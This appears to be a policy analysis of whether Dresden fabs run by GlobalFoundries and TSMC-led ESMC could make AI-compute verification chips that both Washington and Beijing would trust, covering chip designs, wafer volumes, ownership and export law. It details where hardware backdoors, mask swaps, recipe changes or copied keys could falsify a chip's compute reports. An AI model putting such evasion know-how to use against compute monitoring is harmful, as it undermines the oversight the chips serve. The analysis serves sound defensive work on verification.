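# European chip foundries as makers of verification chips that both the United States and China could trust

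## What is a verification chip, and what must the factory that makes it provide?

A verification chip is a small security chip that measures, records or signs facts about the use of AI hardware, so that another state can check them. No such chip is yet in service under any treaty. Researchers have proposed several designs because the United States and China may each one day want to limit, or at least monitor, how the other trains and runs its most capable AI models, and neither is likely to accept limits without a way to check that the other keeps them. Ordinary spying is of limited use, since a satellite can find a data centre but cannot show what the machines inside are computing. The computations also involve models, data and code that both governments regard as secret. A chip that reported only a few agreed facts would allow each side to check the other without exposing those secrets,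 provided both sides trusted it.

A state that expects its rival to cheat has reason to expect cheating in the chip factory as well, so it will find a verification chip hard to trust. One answer is to make the chips outside both countries. Europe has a number of working fabs (factories that make chips on silicon wafers), and some of them belong to foundries, which are companies that make chips to other companies' designs. Whether any of these fabs could do the job depends first on what the chip has to do and how it is made, and then on who owns the fab, which export laws bind it and how exposed it is to Chinese pressure.

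### Two designs

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip and its memory inside a tamper-proof enclosure with an auxiliary chip called the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, with access to all data and instructions going in or out and to part of the AI chip's internal state. It encrypts outgoing data and signs statements with a private key, a secret number that stays inside the device. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a statement came from that device and has not been altered. Many devices can combine their signed records into one general claim, for instance that training a model took fewer than an agreed number of arithmetic operations, without revealing the exact number. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a detection circuit wipes the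 key so that the device can no longer sign statements.

The guarantee processor can also enforce rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it might stop the AI chip from running unless the device installs a firmware update every three months or so. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could hold the power to write the rules. This enforcement power makes a hardware backdoor, a hidden change to a chip that lets someone bypass its protections, more dangerous. Someone with a backdoor into a guarantee processor might be able to read a rival's models or switch off its data centres, as well as falsify reports. In *Part III* of the same study, Aarne and Petrie (2025) doubt that one bloc could build the guarantee processors for another, since a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism might let the builder restrict the other side's chips.

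*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to verify AI work by monitoring a data centre's network, without changing the AI chips. Hardware on the network computes a cryptographic commitment for all the traffic, a short string that fixes what the data were without revealing them. The state under inspection later brings the data into a neutral data centre that both sides have built and checked together. Software there confirms that the data match the earlier commitments, runs the agreed tests on them and releases only the results. If the operator substituted data from a harmless training run, they would not match the commitments.

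*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar device, usually called a network tap. "Mutually vetted devices" intercept the data that AI chips exchange, which is then analyzed for discrepancies with what the operator declared. The paper presents the tap as one of six largely independent layers of verification, with the advantage that engineers could retrofit it to AI chips already in use, though the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip. A tap that only reads traffic is also less dangerous to its host than a guarantee processor, because tampering could make it misreport or leak the traffic but could not make it halt the computation.

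Both designs depend on a root of trust, the part of a chip that holds secret keys and checks software at start-up. If that part is compromised, no later signature can be trusted. Some researchers therefore want to do without a mutually trusted chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway device for the link between a data centre and the outside world, using active and passive taps. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* pursues the same goal by controlling how information can move between the parts of the system. Like the guarantee processor, these designs exist only on paper. If they work, there will be much less need for a neutral fab, and a government that found it too hard to choose one would have good reason to try them first.

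### How a chip gets made, and what could go wrong

Engineers begin by describing the chip's behaviour in a specialised programming language. Software turns this description into a network of logic gates and then into a layout, the exact geometry of every layer. The layout has to follow the fab's process design kit, a set of files, usually confidential, that describe what the fab can make. A hostile designer could plant a subtle weakness, for example in the circuit that produces random numbers for the keys. Aarne and Petrie note that the US National Security Agency has long been suspected of doing something similar to two American encryption standards. They propose an open design, perhaps building on an existing open-source project such as OpenTitan, and an international review in which the designers justify each choice. This leaves a gap, because even an open design normally uses closed blocks,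 such as memory and input-output circuits, from the fab or its suppliers.

A mask shop then writes each layer of the layout onto a mask, a patterned plate that the fab uses to print that layer on the wafer. A moderately complex chip needs a few dozen masks. Someone who controls the mask data could add or change a small piece of circuitry, and the change would appear in every chip of the run. Mask-making is often a separate business from the fab, sometimes in another country, so a state that trusts the fab must still decide whether to trust the masks.

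Wafer processing comes next and is the step that needs the fab itself. Over two or three months, the wafers go through hundreds of operations that deposit, print, etch and implant material. A hostile insider could alter the process recipe without changing the layout, so that certain transistors behave differently. This is harder to spot under a microscope than an extra circuit. The insider could also slip in wafers printed from other masks.

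A packaging plant then saws the wafer into chips, mounts them and connects them to the pins or solder balls that join them to a circuit board. An attacker at the plant could swap chips or add a component inside the package. Most of the world's packaging capacity is in Asia, so a wafer made in Europe may well be sent abroad for packaging unless the parties pay to keep it in Europe.

An attacker could also exploit the testing process. A test machine needs access to a chip's internal circuits, and a hostile tester could leave that access open in the finished product or let a doctored chip pass. Aarne and Petrie want a party other than the manufacturer to test the chips. They also want chips from each production line to be sent to testing sites at random, so that nobody can direct a bad batch to a site that would pass it.

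The last step is loading the keys. The chip either receives a private key or generates one, and somebody records the matching public key. An attacker can do the most damage for the least effort at this step, because anyone who copies the private keys can forge reports from a physically perfect chip, and no inspection of the silicon will reveal the copying. The safest arrangement is for each chip to generate its own key internally, in front of witnesses from both sides, so that no copy exists elsewhere. This works only if the random number circuit from the design stage produces numbers that nobody can predict.

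So a trusted fab protects the middle of the chain. The two governments could jointly supervise design and key loading in almost any building they agreed on, and could do the same for packaging and testing with somewhat more difficulty. They could not set up a fab so easily, because one costs billions of euros and takes years to build. The choice of fab therefore matters more than the choice of any other site, even though the fab is not the easiest site to attack.

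### Integrity, continuity and confidentiality

A candidate fab can be judged separately on integrity, continuity and confidentiality. Integrity means that the chips it makes match the agreed design. Continuity means that a rival cannot stop the supply. Confidentiality means that neither making the chips nor inspecting how they are made leaks secrets.

To demonstrate the integrity of its chips, a fab has to let outsiders in to check its work. Aarne and Petrie propose locking its machines, where feasible, so that each needs authorisation from an international representative before it makes anything other than the agreed design. They would add cameras, strict access controls, background checks on staff for links to intelligence agencies, and perhaps one resident observer from each major bloc. Inspectors could also take apart a sample of finished chips and compare them with the layout. Few commercial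 fabs have accepted anything like this, and a fab that refused might be making chips that match the agreed design without being able to show it.

Continuity of supply has little to do with the quality of the chips, because a government can interrupt a fab through its owner, the makers of its machines and software, or its supplies of materials. An interruption is obvious once deliveries stop, whereas a backdoor may go unnoticed for as long as the agreement lasts. The parties can also stockpile chips in case of an interruption, but a stockpile doesn't protect against a backdoor.

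Both the chip's secrets and the fab's need protection. The fab's staff might learn something about the chip's keys or protections, which is a reason to load the keys elsewhere. The inspectors who guard the chip's integrity might learn the fab's process recipes or see the designs of its other customers, some of whom may make parts for weapons. Closer inspection gives stronger evidence of integrity but exposes more of the fab's confidential information. A production line that ran only verification chips during inspections would ease this conflict but add to the cost.

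A fab can pass one test and fail another. If a fab in a neutral country belongs to a company based in one of the two rivals, inspectors from both sides might follow every wafer through it and agree that the chips are sound, but the owner's home government could still order the company to stop deliveries the next week. A fab with independent owners and a full order book from carmakers might have a very secure supply, but those carmakers might forbid foreign officials from entering the clean room. Washington and Beijing would also rate the same fab differently, since each worries about the other's influence and gives less weight to its own.

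### What the chip demands of the manufacturing process

The industry sorts manufacturing technology into generations called process nodes, named by a length such as 130 nm or 22 nm, with smaller numbers for denser chips. AI chips need the newest nodes, which very few companies can produce, but verification chips do not. Harack and colleagues point out that a competitive AI chip requires leading performance, while sensors, data transmission and most other functions do not. They also argue for older nodes because nobody can check the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it, and how rivals might verify such a chip or produce one together is an open problem. Larger features are easier to image and compare with a layout, so an older process is often better for establishing trust.

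The manufacturing process must still meet a minimum standard, which depends mostly on the speed of the link being monitored. For illustration, one link between AI chips might carry 100 gigabytes a second and another 1 terabyte. A tap has to compute a digital fingerprint, or hash, of all the data that passes. A straightforward circuit for SHA-256, a very common hash function, processes 512 bits in 64 clock cycles, or 8 bits per cycle. At an assumed clock speed of 500 MHz, that is 4 gigabits a second. The slower link carries 800 gigabits a second and would need 200 of these circuits, while the faster would need 2,000. Other hash functions process more bits per cycle, but the chip must also receive the signal, and receivers for the fastest links need fast transistors. A 22 nm process is much better suited to this than a 130 nm one.

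If a designer leaves the fast work to ordinary network electronics and uses the trusted chip only for signatures, whichever part computes the fingerprint must still be trustworthy, because a signature on a false fingerprint proves nothing. The split does work when the data arrive slowly. Baker and colleagues describe another layer in which sensors measure such things as a data centre's power use, and a chip that signs a power reading every second would need almost no speed. The kind of fab required therefore depends on what the chip must monitor under the agreement. The guarantee processor is one of the more demanding cases, because all the AI chip's outside traffic passes through it and it must also run general software.

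The cryptography on a verification chip does not need a leading-edge manufacturing process. Makers of bank cards and passports have for many years put signature circuits, random number generators and defences against eavesdropping on small chips made with much older processes. Signatures meant to withstand a future quantum computer need more memory and somewhat more chip area, but an older process can still supply both.

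Secure non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off, is a more awkward requirement. The chip must hold a private key for years and erase it within moments if someone breaks in. It should also keep a counter that only goes up, to prevent anyone from reinstalling old firmware with known flaws. Card makers usually rely on flash memory built into the chip, which is common at 40 nm and above and rare below 28 nm. Fabs with newer processes offer substitutes such as magnetic or resistive memory, or tiny fuses that a circuit can burn but not restore. Because speed favours newer nodes and memory favours older ones, a fab somewhere between 20 and 65 nm with a proven secure memory would suit most versions of the chip. A slow signing chip could come from an older line.

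### How many wafers would it take?

Volume turns out to be a smaller obstacle than one might expect. The number of chip sites on a round wafer is roughly

N ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

where d is the wafer's diameter and S the area of one chip. The first term divides the wafer's area by the chip's, and the second subtracts the incomplete chips around the edge. Everything else in the calculation is an assumption. The newer process runs on 300 mm wafers and fits the design into 10 mm². The older one runs on 200 mm wafers and needs 50 mm² for the same design. In both cases 80% of the chips work. The fivefold difference in area is a guess, since logic shrinks by more than that between distant nodes while input-output circuits shrink by much less.

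| | 10 mm² chip, 300 mm wafer | 50 mm² chip, 200 mm wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Sites per wafer | about 6,860 | about 565 |
| Good chips per wafer at 80% yield | about 5,490 | about 450 |
| Wafers for 10 million chips | about 1,800 | about 22,000 |
| Wafers for 20.2 million chips | about 3,700 | about 45,000 |

The last row corresponds to one verification chip for each of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) takes that figure from the research group Epoch AI, which attributes 1.12 million of the AI chips to China. Any real programme would have to cover a larger stock, because the stock keeps growing, but it might need far fewer than one verification chip per AI chip. If one tap served a server of eight AI chips, 2.5 million taps would cover the current stock, and making them would take about 460 of the larger wafers.

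A large 300 mm fab starts tens of thousands of wafers a month, so even the full 3,700 wafers would be a small order. Verification chips for all the AI chips attributed to China would take only about 200 wafers. Making ten million of the bigger chips on the older process would be slow but possible. A 200 mm line that handles 10,000 wafers a month would need more than two months of its entire output, and in practice much longer, because it has other customers.

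If a few thousand wafers cover the world's stock, the parties could have the fab make several years' supply in one production run, under inspection, and store it under joint seal. A later embargo would then do much less harm. It would still do harm if researchers found a flaw in the chip and the parties needed a corrected version, so a stockpile cannot replace a dependable fab.

### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

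The United States and China have no agreement that calls for these chips, but they have begun talking about AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists AI discussions among the main results of the summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that a first dialogue on AI followed in September, as part of the two countries' trade consultations. After Xi visited Washington later that month, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a regular "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI, and a channel for each side to alert the other to incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) records that China's State Council published nearly the same text with "AI" in place of "SI".

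Few details of the dialogue and incident channel are public. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) noted that the White House did not define an incident. Around the same time, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

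Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both wanted "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

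Exchanging test methods and warning each other of accidents both require each side to trust what the other reports, and so far as the public record shows, neither government has proposed verification hardware. Researchers outside government have gone further. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by twelve authors from the United States, China and Europe, set out three complementary approaches on 24 November, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. It also discusses how the two countries might pursue research and development on verification that both could trust, and warns that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need further testing. It does not specify a chip or choose who should make it. The Washington think tank IFP has urged the US government to use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

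### Why Europe comes into it

None of the works discussed here makes the case for Europe, which is an inference from their proposals. Harack and colleagues come closest. They suggest that rivals could come to trust verification hardware by producing it together in a fab with an older process, but they name no country and list the prospects for such joint production among the questions that need research. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton argues that Britain should develop verification technology, but the proposal covers research and industry, not a fab. No American, Chinese or European official is known to have suggested a European fab for this purpose.

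Europe offers a combination that few other places do. It lies outside the territory of both rivals, has fabs in the range of processes that the chip needs, and has a long-established industry in chips for bank cards, passports and cars, whose engineers already work with secure memory and key loading. Taiwan and South Korea also have excellent fabs, but Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory, and South Korea hosts American troops. Germany hosts American troops too, and most EU members belong to NATO, so for Beijing, Europe is at best less objectionable than the alternatives. A fab in Europe may also have to take orders from elsewhere, since the most capable candidate for making this kind of chip, in Dresden, has an American parent company.

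## Can GlobalFoundries' Dresden fab serve both sides when its parent is American?

GlobalFoundries, based in Malta, New York, runs a fab in Dresden that makes chips on 300 mm wafers. The most important process there, according to heise's *Globalfoundries receives 495 million euros for foundry expansion*, is 22FDX, a 22 nm form of FD-SOI. In FD-SOI, each transistor sits in a very thin film of silicon on an insulating layer, which reduces current leakage and so saves power. The fab specialises in microcontrollers with built-in memory, analog circuits and radio chips, and a verification chip would fit this range.

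The fab has far more capacity than verification chips would need. Design & Reuse's *GlobalFoundries marks Dresden expansion milestone, announces next-generation platform for Physical AI* (October 2026), a company announcement, gives the fab's capacity as up to 950,000 wafers a year, depending on the mix of products. At that rate, the roughly 3,700 wafers needed to cover the world's frontier AI chips would take about a day and a half of output. The company is spending €1.1 billion on an expansion called SPRINT, which should bring capacity to more than one million wafers a year by the end of 2028. Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries tops out Dresden expansion* (2026) calculates the increase as at least 5%. heise's earlier figure of 1.1 million wafers would make it about 16%.

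Germany is contributing €495 million, or 45% of the cost, under the European Chips Act, the EU's programme to support its chip industry. Heise reported that, in return, the Dresden fab must give priority to EU orders in a crisis. That could delay chips for a US-China agreement unless the EU counted them among its own orders.

The October announcement also introduced FDX Fusion, a successor process with "7nm-like" digital performance and embedded memory. It might suit a verification chip on a very fast link. But GlobalFoundries still has to develop it, and wants to do so under a European subsidy programme that needs the German government's approval, so an agreement in the next few years would have to rely on 22FDX.

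### The security chip that Fraunhofer designed

The best evidence that Dresden could make a verification chip is that it has already made something close to one. In 2026 three institutes of Fraunhofer, a German applied research organisation, presented a root of trust that GlobalFoundries had made for them in its 22FDX process. They based it on OpenTitan, an open-source design that Google launched in 2019 and the British non-profit lowRISC manages. Andreas Seelos-Zankl, a Fraunhofer project manager, said in Fraunhofer IIS's *Transparent, customizable, post-quantum secure, and CRA-compliant* that the team wanted a chip that was built from publicly available hardware and designed and made in Germany. Aarne and Petrie had much the same starting point in mind for their guarantee processor.

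Fraunhofer IIS's product sheet, *RISC-V Secure Element*, lists a 32-bit processor running at 100 MHz, 256 kilobytes of working memory, and 2 megabytes of magnetic memory (MRAM) in place of flash. It also lists 4 kilobytes of one-time fuses, which could serve as the firmware counter. The chip generates random numbers, stores keys and checks its software at start-up. For remote attestation, it can sign a statement of what software it is running, which someone elsewhere can then check. Special circuits speed up ordinary signatures and newer ones meant to resist quantum computers.

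The list lacks China's national cryptographic algorithms, SM2, SM3 and SM4, which Beijing might well want alongside the American standards. Fraunhofer offers to add algorithms, so a redesign could include them. The chip also lacks speed. If its SHA-256 circuit has a straightforward design, it can process about 100 megabytes a second at 100 MHz, a thousandth of what a link carrying 100 gigabytes a second would need. On its own, the chip could sign power readings or summaries from other devices. To monitor a fast link, a designer would have to build it into a larger chip, where it would hold the keys. Fraunhofer provides an interface for this and will make variants in small quantities.

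The chip's resistance to attack is less certain. According to the product sheet, Fraunhofer has "designed and tested" it to withstand side-channel attacks, which recover keys from small variations in power use and other signals, and fault attacks, which disturb the chip until it makes a revealing mistake. Yet according to the announcement, the laboratory evaluation of physical resilience was still to come, and only such testing can settle whether open-source hardware is secure. Perhaps the designers ran early tests and left the full evaluation for later. Fraunhofer was already using microscopes to check the structure of the finished chip. The product sheet also calls the chip "certifiable" at level EAL4+ of Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, but this is a weaker claim than saying it has been certified.

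Fraunhofer AISEC, the institute due to carry out the attacks, also helped to design the chip. It is a respected laboratory, and its *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* describes its role as a security tester for the wider OpenTitan project. A government that distrusted the designers would still want its own laboratory to repeat the attacks.

### What stays in Europe

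A chip's design data and masks often cross several borders before wafer production begins. In June 2026 GlobalFoundries and Qualinx, a Dutch designer of satellite-navigation chips, announced that they had kept the whole process in Europe for a Qualinx chip made in Dresden. Design & Reuse's *GlobalFoundries and Qualinx demonstrate first European sovereign manufacturing flow for security‑critical semiconductors* reports that design intake, mask services and wafer production all take place inside the EU, and that no sensitive design data or physical materials leave Europe. For a verification chip, this would mean fewer sites to inspect and fewer borders at which someone could swap a mask.

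The Qualinx chip was a first run, and much of the system was not yet in place. GlobalFoundries planned to have a fully automated version running by the end of 2026 and to open it in 2027 to customers in aerospace, defence and critical infrastructure. Only then would it bring European mask houses, packaging and testing companies, and suppliers of ready-made circuit blocks into its regular business. It was also still assessing with Deutsche Telekom how to keep production data on European networks and in European data centres. In October it still described Europe-only processes and data flows as something the expansion would enable. The Fraunhofer chip is some reassurance about packaging, which the institutes already have done in the EU.

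### Who owns the fab

GlobalFoundries, the parent, is only partly American. Its head office is in New York State and its shares trade on Nasdaq, but its annual report for 2025, *Form 20-F*, gives the Cayman Islands as its place of incorporation. Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund of the Emirate of Abu Dhabi, owns most of the shares. It sold 22 million of them in May 2026, reducing its stake from 77% to 73%, according to EnterpriseAM's *Mubadala capitalizes on US stock rally with USD 1.9 bn GlobalFoundries sale*. GlobalFoundries has since issued new shares to the US government, so Mubadala's stake has probably fallen to a little under 70%, or soon will.

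The US government became a GlobalFoundries shareholder only in 2026. It agreed to take about 1% in May (VermontBiz, *GlobalFoundries launches Quantum Technology Solutions, US to take 1% stake in GF*) and about 4% more in October. The company's chief executive, Tim Breen, said the government's holding would rise from 3% to 7% (Dina, 2026, *GlobalFoundries to run two Japan-funded fabs as US stake rises to 7%*). Under its trade deal with the Trump administration, Japan is putting up to $21 billion into two fabs at the company's site in Malta, New York, and GlobalFoundries will earn fees for running them for at least 20 years.

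A 7% holding cannot outvote Mubadala, but US public money gives Washington further influence. In 2024 and 2025 the Commerce Department promised up to $1.575 billion under the CHIPS and Science Act. GlobalFoundries told investors that the contract restricts certain changes of control, and that it also restricts expanding manufacturing, doing joint research or licensing technology in certain countries. The government can also try to recover the money if the company breaks the terms. In September 2026 the department added up to $375 million for quantum chips (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with GlobalFoundries*, 2026). These two awards alone total more than three times the German aid for Dresden.

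The US Defense Department is also a customer, and in 2023 it signed a ten-year contract with GlobalFoundries worth up to $3.1 billion. It has accredited the company's fabs in New York and Vermont to make sensitive military chips, but not the one in Dresden. A foreign state owns most of GlobalFoundries, so the company's security clearance depends on agreements that limit the owner's influence over classified work. GlobalFoundries warns that it could lose the clearance if it broke those agreements.

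### What Washington could demand

Under most American sanctions and export rules, a company organised in Germany is not a "US person", even if Americans own it. The US government therefore has power over the Dresden fab mainly through the people who run the parent, who live and work in the United States, where the parent also has fabs, contracts and subsidies it could lose. The government may also have more direct power over the Dresden operating companies. They are "LLC & Co. KGs", German partnerships managed by a limited liability company, and if that managing company is organised under US law, it is itself a US person.

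Information is the easiest thing for US authorities to demand. A US court or investigator can subpoena the head office, and the company must then produce any relevant documents within its "possession, custody or control", wherever they are. A parent usually has control of a file if it can get it from its subsidiary by asking. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a foreign law against handing over evidence does not by itself prevent an American court from ordering a company to do so. European data protection law would do little to protect circuit layouts, since it covers personal data. The German government could do more by classifying the files as state secrets, which would make it a crime to pass them on.

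The European flow keeps design files out of foreign data centres, but it does not change who can give orders to the managers in Dresden. GlobalFoundries did not say in June what it would do if a US court ordered it to hand over a file it had promised to keep in Europe. This may matter less for a verification chip, because the files contain few secrets about the chip if its design is open and each chip generates its own key. The fab's process recipes are more sensitive, because they would help someone alter the chip without changing its layout.

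The US government could also try to stop deliveries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, can tell a single company by letter that it now needs a licence for a particular product or customer. Nvidia received such a letter about its AI chips in August 2022. The bureau's rules apply to American goods, technology and people anywhere in the world, and to some foreign-made chips regardless of who owns the fab. They are much easier to enforce when the head office is American, because its managers can tell the Dresden managers to stop and, if they hesitate, withhold the software, process files and engineering help that the group supplies. GlobalFoundries warns that changes in such rules might force it to "suspend or terminate existing businesses or relationships with little to no notice".

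European governments and courts have resisted US attempts to block sales by American-owned companies in Europe. In 1964 Fruehauf-France, a trailer maker under American majority ownership, agreed to supply trailers to a French truck company, which would sell them on to China. The US Treasury told the American parent to have the contract cancelled. The French directors went to court, the court appointed a temporary administrator to carry out the contract, and the Treasury gave way. In 1982 Washington tried to stop American companies' European subsidiaries from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The French government ordered one of them, Dresser France, to deliver anyway. The Commerce Department then cut the firm off from American goods and technology, until President Reagan lifted the measures that November.

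German law today offers some of the same possibilities. The EU's blocking statute, which forbids companies to obey certain American sanctions, applies only to listed laws on Cuba and Iran, not to export controls against China. Germany's foreign trade rules forbid a resident company to declare that it is joining a boycott of another country, but they do not oblige it to deliver. In an emergency, the German government can take over the running of a company, as it did in April 2022 with Gazprom Germania, the German subsidiary of Russia's state gas company. Doing the same to an American-run fab to secure deliveries to China would be an extraordinary step against an ally. It might not work for long either, because a fab depends much more on its parent's technology and on American toolmakers than a trailer factory does.

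The third possibility, that Washington might have the chips altered, is the most serious for a verification agreement. No ordinary American law allows the government to order a manufacturer to hide a backdoor in chips made in Germany, and anyone who did so there would risk prosecution under German criminal law. Beijing would probably worry more about secret cooperation than about legal orders. From 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. For decades governments around the world, though not China's, bought machines whose encrypted messages the two agencies could read. The case is old, but it makes a European location and German supervision less reassuring.

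### The 2024 settlement and the company's business in China

In November 2024 the US Commerce Department fined GlobalFoundries $500,000 for 74 shipments of wafers, worth about $17 million, to SJ Semiconductor, a Chinese company on the US Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send American goods to companies on that list, and GlobalFoundries did not have one. It reported the shipments itself and blamed a data-entry error. The order named the company's American units, not the Dresden fab.

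The fine was tiny for a company with quarterly revenue of $1.9 billion, but export violations can have other consequences. GlobalFoundries disclosed that past accidental violations, which led only to warning letters or minor penalties, put it in default under some of its loan agreements. The lenders waived the defaults, but they don't have to do so again. GlobalFoundries therefore has good reason to stop a doubtful shipment before anyone orders it to, which would affect customers in China first.

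GlobalFoundries still wants Chinese customers. It describes its direct business in China as material and has sales and design-support operations there. In 2017 it began a joint project with the city of Chengdu for a fab that was to run 22FDX, but the fab never went into production. The company now expects Chinese customers to favour domestic suppliers, and it fears that subsidised Chinese fabs will push down prices for chips at 28 nm and above. Chinese firms evidently don't mind using its chips in ordinary products, but a chip that reports on China's AI data centres to the United States would be harder to trust, because the US government would gain directly from a hidden flaw in it.

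### How Washington and Beijing might judge the fab

The likely views of both governments are an inference from their interests.

Washington has good reasons to trust GlobalFoundries. The Defense Department has worked with the company for years and knows its security staff, the Commerce Department both regulates it and owns shares in it, and the company reported its own export violation. If the agreement collapsed, Washington could probably stop further deliveries to China within days. Its doubts would concern the Dresden fab, which lacks the accreditation of the company's American fabs, and where a Chinese agent on the staff could tamper with a wafer as easily as an American agent could. The United States would also have to accept Chinese inspectors in a clean room where the company makes parts for Western defence customers.

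For Beijing, most of these advantages count against the fab. The company's managers answer to American courts, its largest subsidies come from Washington, and the US government's stake has grown to several per cent within a year. The new capacity in Dresden also has a military purpose. The German aid, which the European Commission approved in December 2025, supports dual-use technologies (civilian technologies with military uses) for aerospace, defence and critical infrastructure (Adhimi, *EU backs German chip fabs with €623m State aid*). GlobalFoundries names defence among the markets for the expansion. Chinese officials could reasonably describe the site as part of the West's military supply chain.

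Beijing's objections would depend on what the chip does. It would almost certainly refuse a guarantee processor from this fab, because of the power a backdoor would give Washington. A chip that only signs power readings could do much less damage, and China might accept it after its own laboratories had examined a large sample. For chips installed in American data centres, Beijing would also worry that the United States could make even a simple one report less computing than had taken place.

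Mubadala's majority stake does little to help. The United Arab Emirates has good relations with Beijing, and an Abu Dhabi fund has no obvious interest in sabotaging an agreement between its two largest partners. But a shareholder cannot release the company's managers from American law. Mubadala also has limited say over the most sensitive American work, and the CHIPS contract restricts its freedom to sell control. Washington might also worry that China could gain influence through Abu Dhabi. A sale of the Dresden fab by Mubadala and GlobalFoundries to a European owner would change the situation more than anything Mubadala could do as a shareholder, but the buyer would still need a licence for the group's process technology.

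The European flow would help both sides follow a chip from the layout to the finished package. It would be most useful if GlobalFoundries let Chinese and American observers watch each step, which it has not offered to do. The flow is intended for European defence ministries, which want to keep foreign governments away from the production line, but Beijing could trust the line only if Chinese inspectors had access to it. GlobalFoundries might satisfy both the ministries and Beijing by running the verification chips as a separate batch, which would be small enough to process with other customers' wafers and files out of sight. If each side also took its chips into storage straight away, Washington would lose most of its power to interrupt the supply, and Beijing's main remaining fear would be a flaw that its inspectors had missed.

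## Would Beijing accept chips from ESMC, a Dresden fab controlled by Taiwan's TSMC?

Dresden will soon have a second large foundry, European Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (ESMC), a joint venture led by Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest foundry. Under the planned ownership, TSMC would hold 70%, and NXP, Bosch and Infineon, three European companies that make chips for cars and industry, would hold 10% each. According to the partners' joint announcement (NXP, 2023), total investment will exceed €10 billion and "the fab will be operated by TSMC."

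Germany is contributing €5 billion to the fab. The European Commission's *Commission approves €5 billion German State aid measure to support ESMC* (2024) describes it as an open foundry, where any customer can place orders. The Commission expects the fab to reach its full capacity of 480,000 wafers a year, or 40,000 a month, by 2029. Verification chips for all the world's frontier AI chips would take less than three days of output at that rate.

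ESMC will offer 28/22 nm processes with conventional flat transistors and 16/12 nm processes with FinFETs, which carry current through a thin upright fin and can shut it off more completely. The 28/22 nm processes would suffice for most verification chips, though 16/12 nm would help on very fast links. The Commission also lists built-in non-volatile memory, which a verification chip needs for its keys. US export rules are stricter for chips at 16/14 nm and below, so the parties would probably choose 28/22 nm if it were fast enough. A design based on Fraunhofer's chip would need new memory and analog circuits, because Fraunhofer designed those for GlobalFoundries' process.

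The fab cannot make chips yet. ESMC reported the first concrete in March 2025, and Landesdirektion Sachsen (2025), a state authority, approved the main building that September. At the topping-out ceremony on 14 September 2026, ESMC's president said the project was on schedule and within budget (Focus Taiwan, *Construction of TSMC fab in Germany on track*, 2026). According to TrendForce's *TSMC Dresden Fab Reportedly Enters Structural Build, Eyes Equipment Move-In in 2H26* (2025), machines were expected to start arriving in the second half of 2026. ESMC advertised for engineers to help install them from 1 October, but it does not seem to have announced that any have arrived. 钛媒体's *台积电德国晶圆厂预计2027年底投产*, a Chinese news brief of 27 November 2026, still gave the end of 2027 for first production.

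A new fab needs time to tune its processes, so ESMC probably could not deliver verification chips before 2028. Inspectors could use the wait to watch the machines being installed and record how each is set up before other customers' wafers enter the building, but Washington and Beijing would have to agree to the inspections within about a year.

### What TSMC controls and what its partners can block

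ESMC is a GmbH, a German limited company. By default, shareholders with a simple majority of the votes can give a GmbH's managing directors binding instructions, so TSMC, with 70%, can do this alone. Changes to the company's articles, including capital increases, need three quarters of the votes cast. TSMC falls just short of that, but its three partners can block a change only if they all vote against it. If one abstains, TSMC has 70 of the 90 votes cast, or nearly 78%. A private shareholder agreement may give the partners further vetoes.

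In its annual report for 2025, NXP claims "significant influence" over ESMC's operations, mainly through its representation on the board. In accounting, this means the power to take part in decisions without controlling them. The German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2023), found that the stakes held by NXP, Bosch and Infineon give them only limited access to the fab's capacity. Each shareholder can ask for information and inspect the books, although the others can vote to refuse if they have reason to fear misuse. A board member from Bosch or Infineon would therefore probably hear of an order to stop deliveries to China, but could not veto it without some special right. A secret change to a process recipe would never come before the board.

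TSMC's role as operator matters more for integrity than its shareholding. It develops its processes in Taiwan and transfers them to its fabs abroad, so ESMC's recipes and process design kit will come from Taiwan. TSMC also makes most of its masks there, probably including those for Dresden unless ESMC arranges otherwise. TSMC checks its customers and their orders. Its engineers in Taiwan help overseas fabs solve problems, so they will presumably see production data from Dresden. GlobalFoundries is building an all-European flow, but ESMC is not known to plan one.

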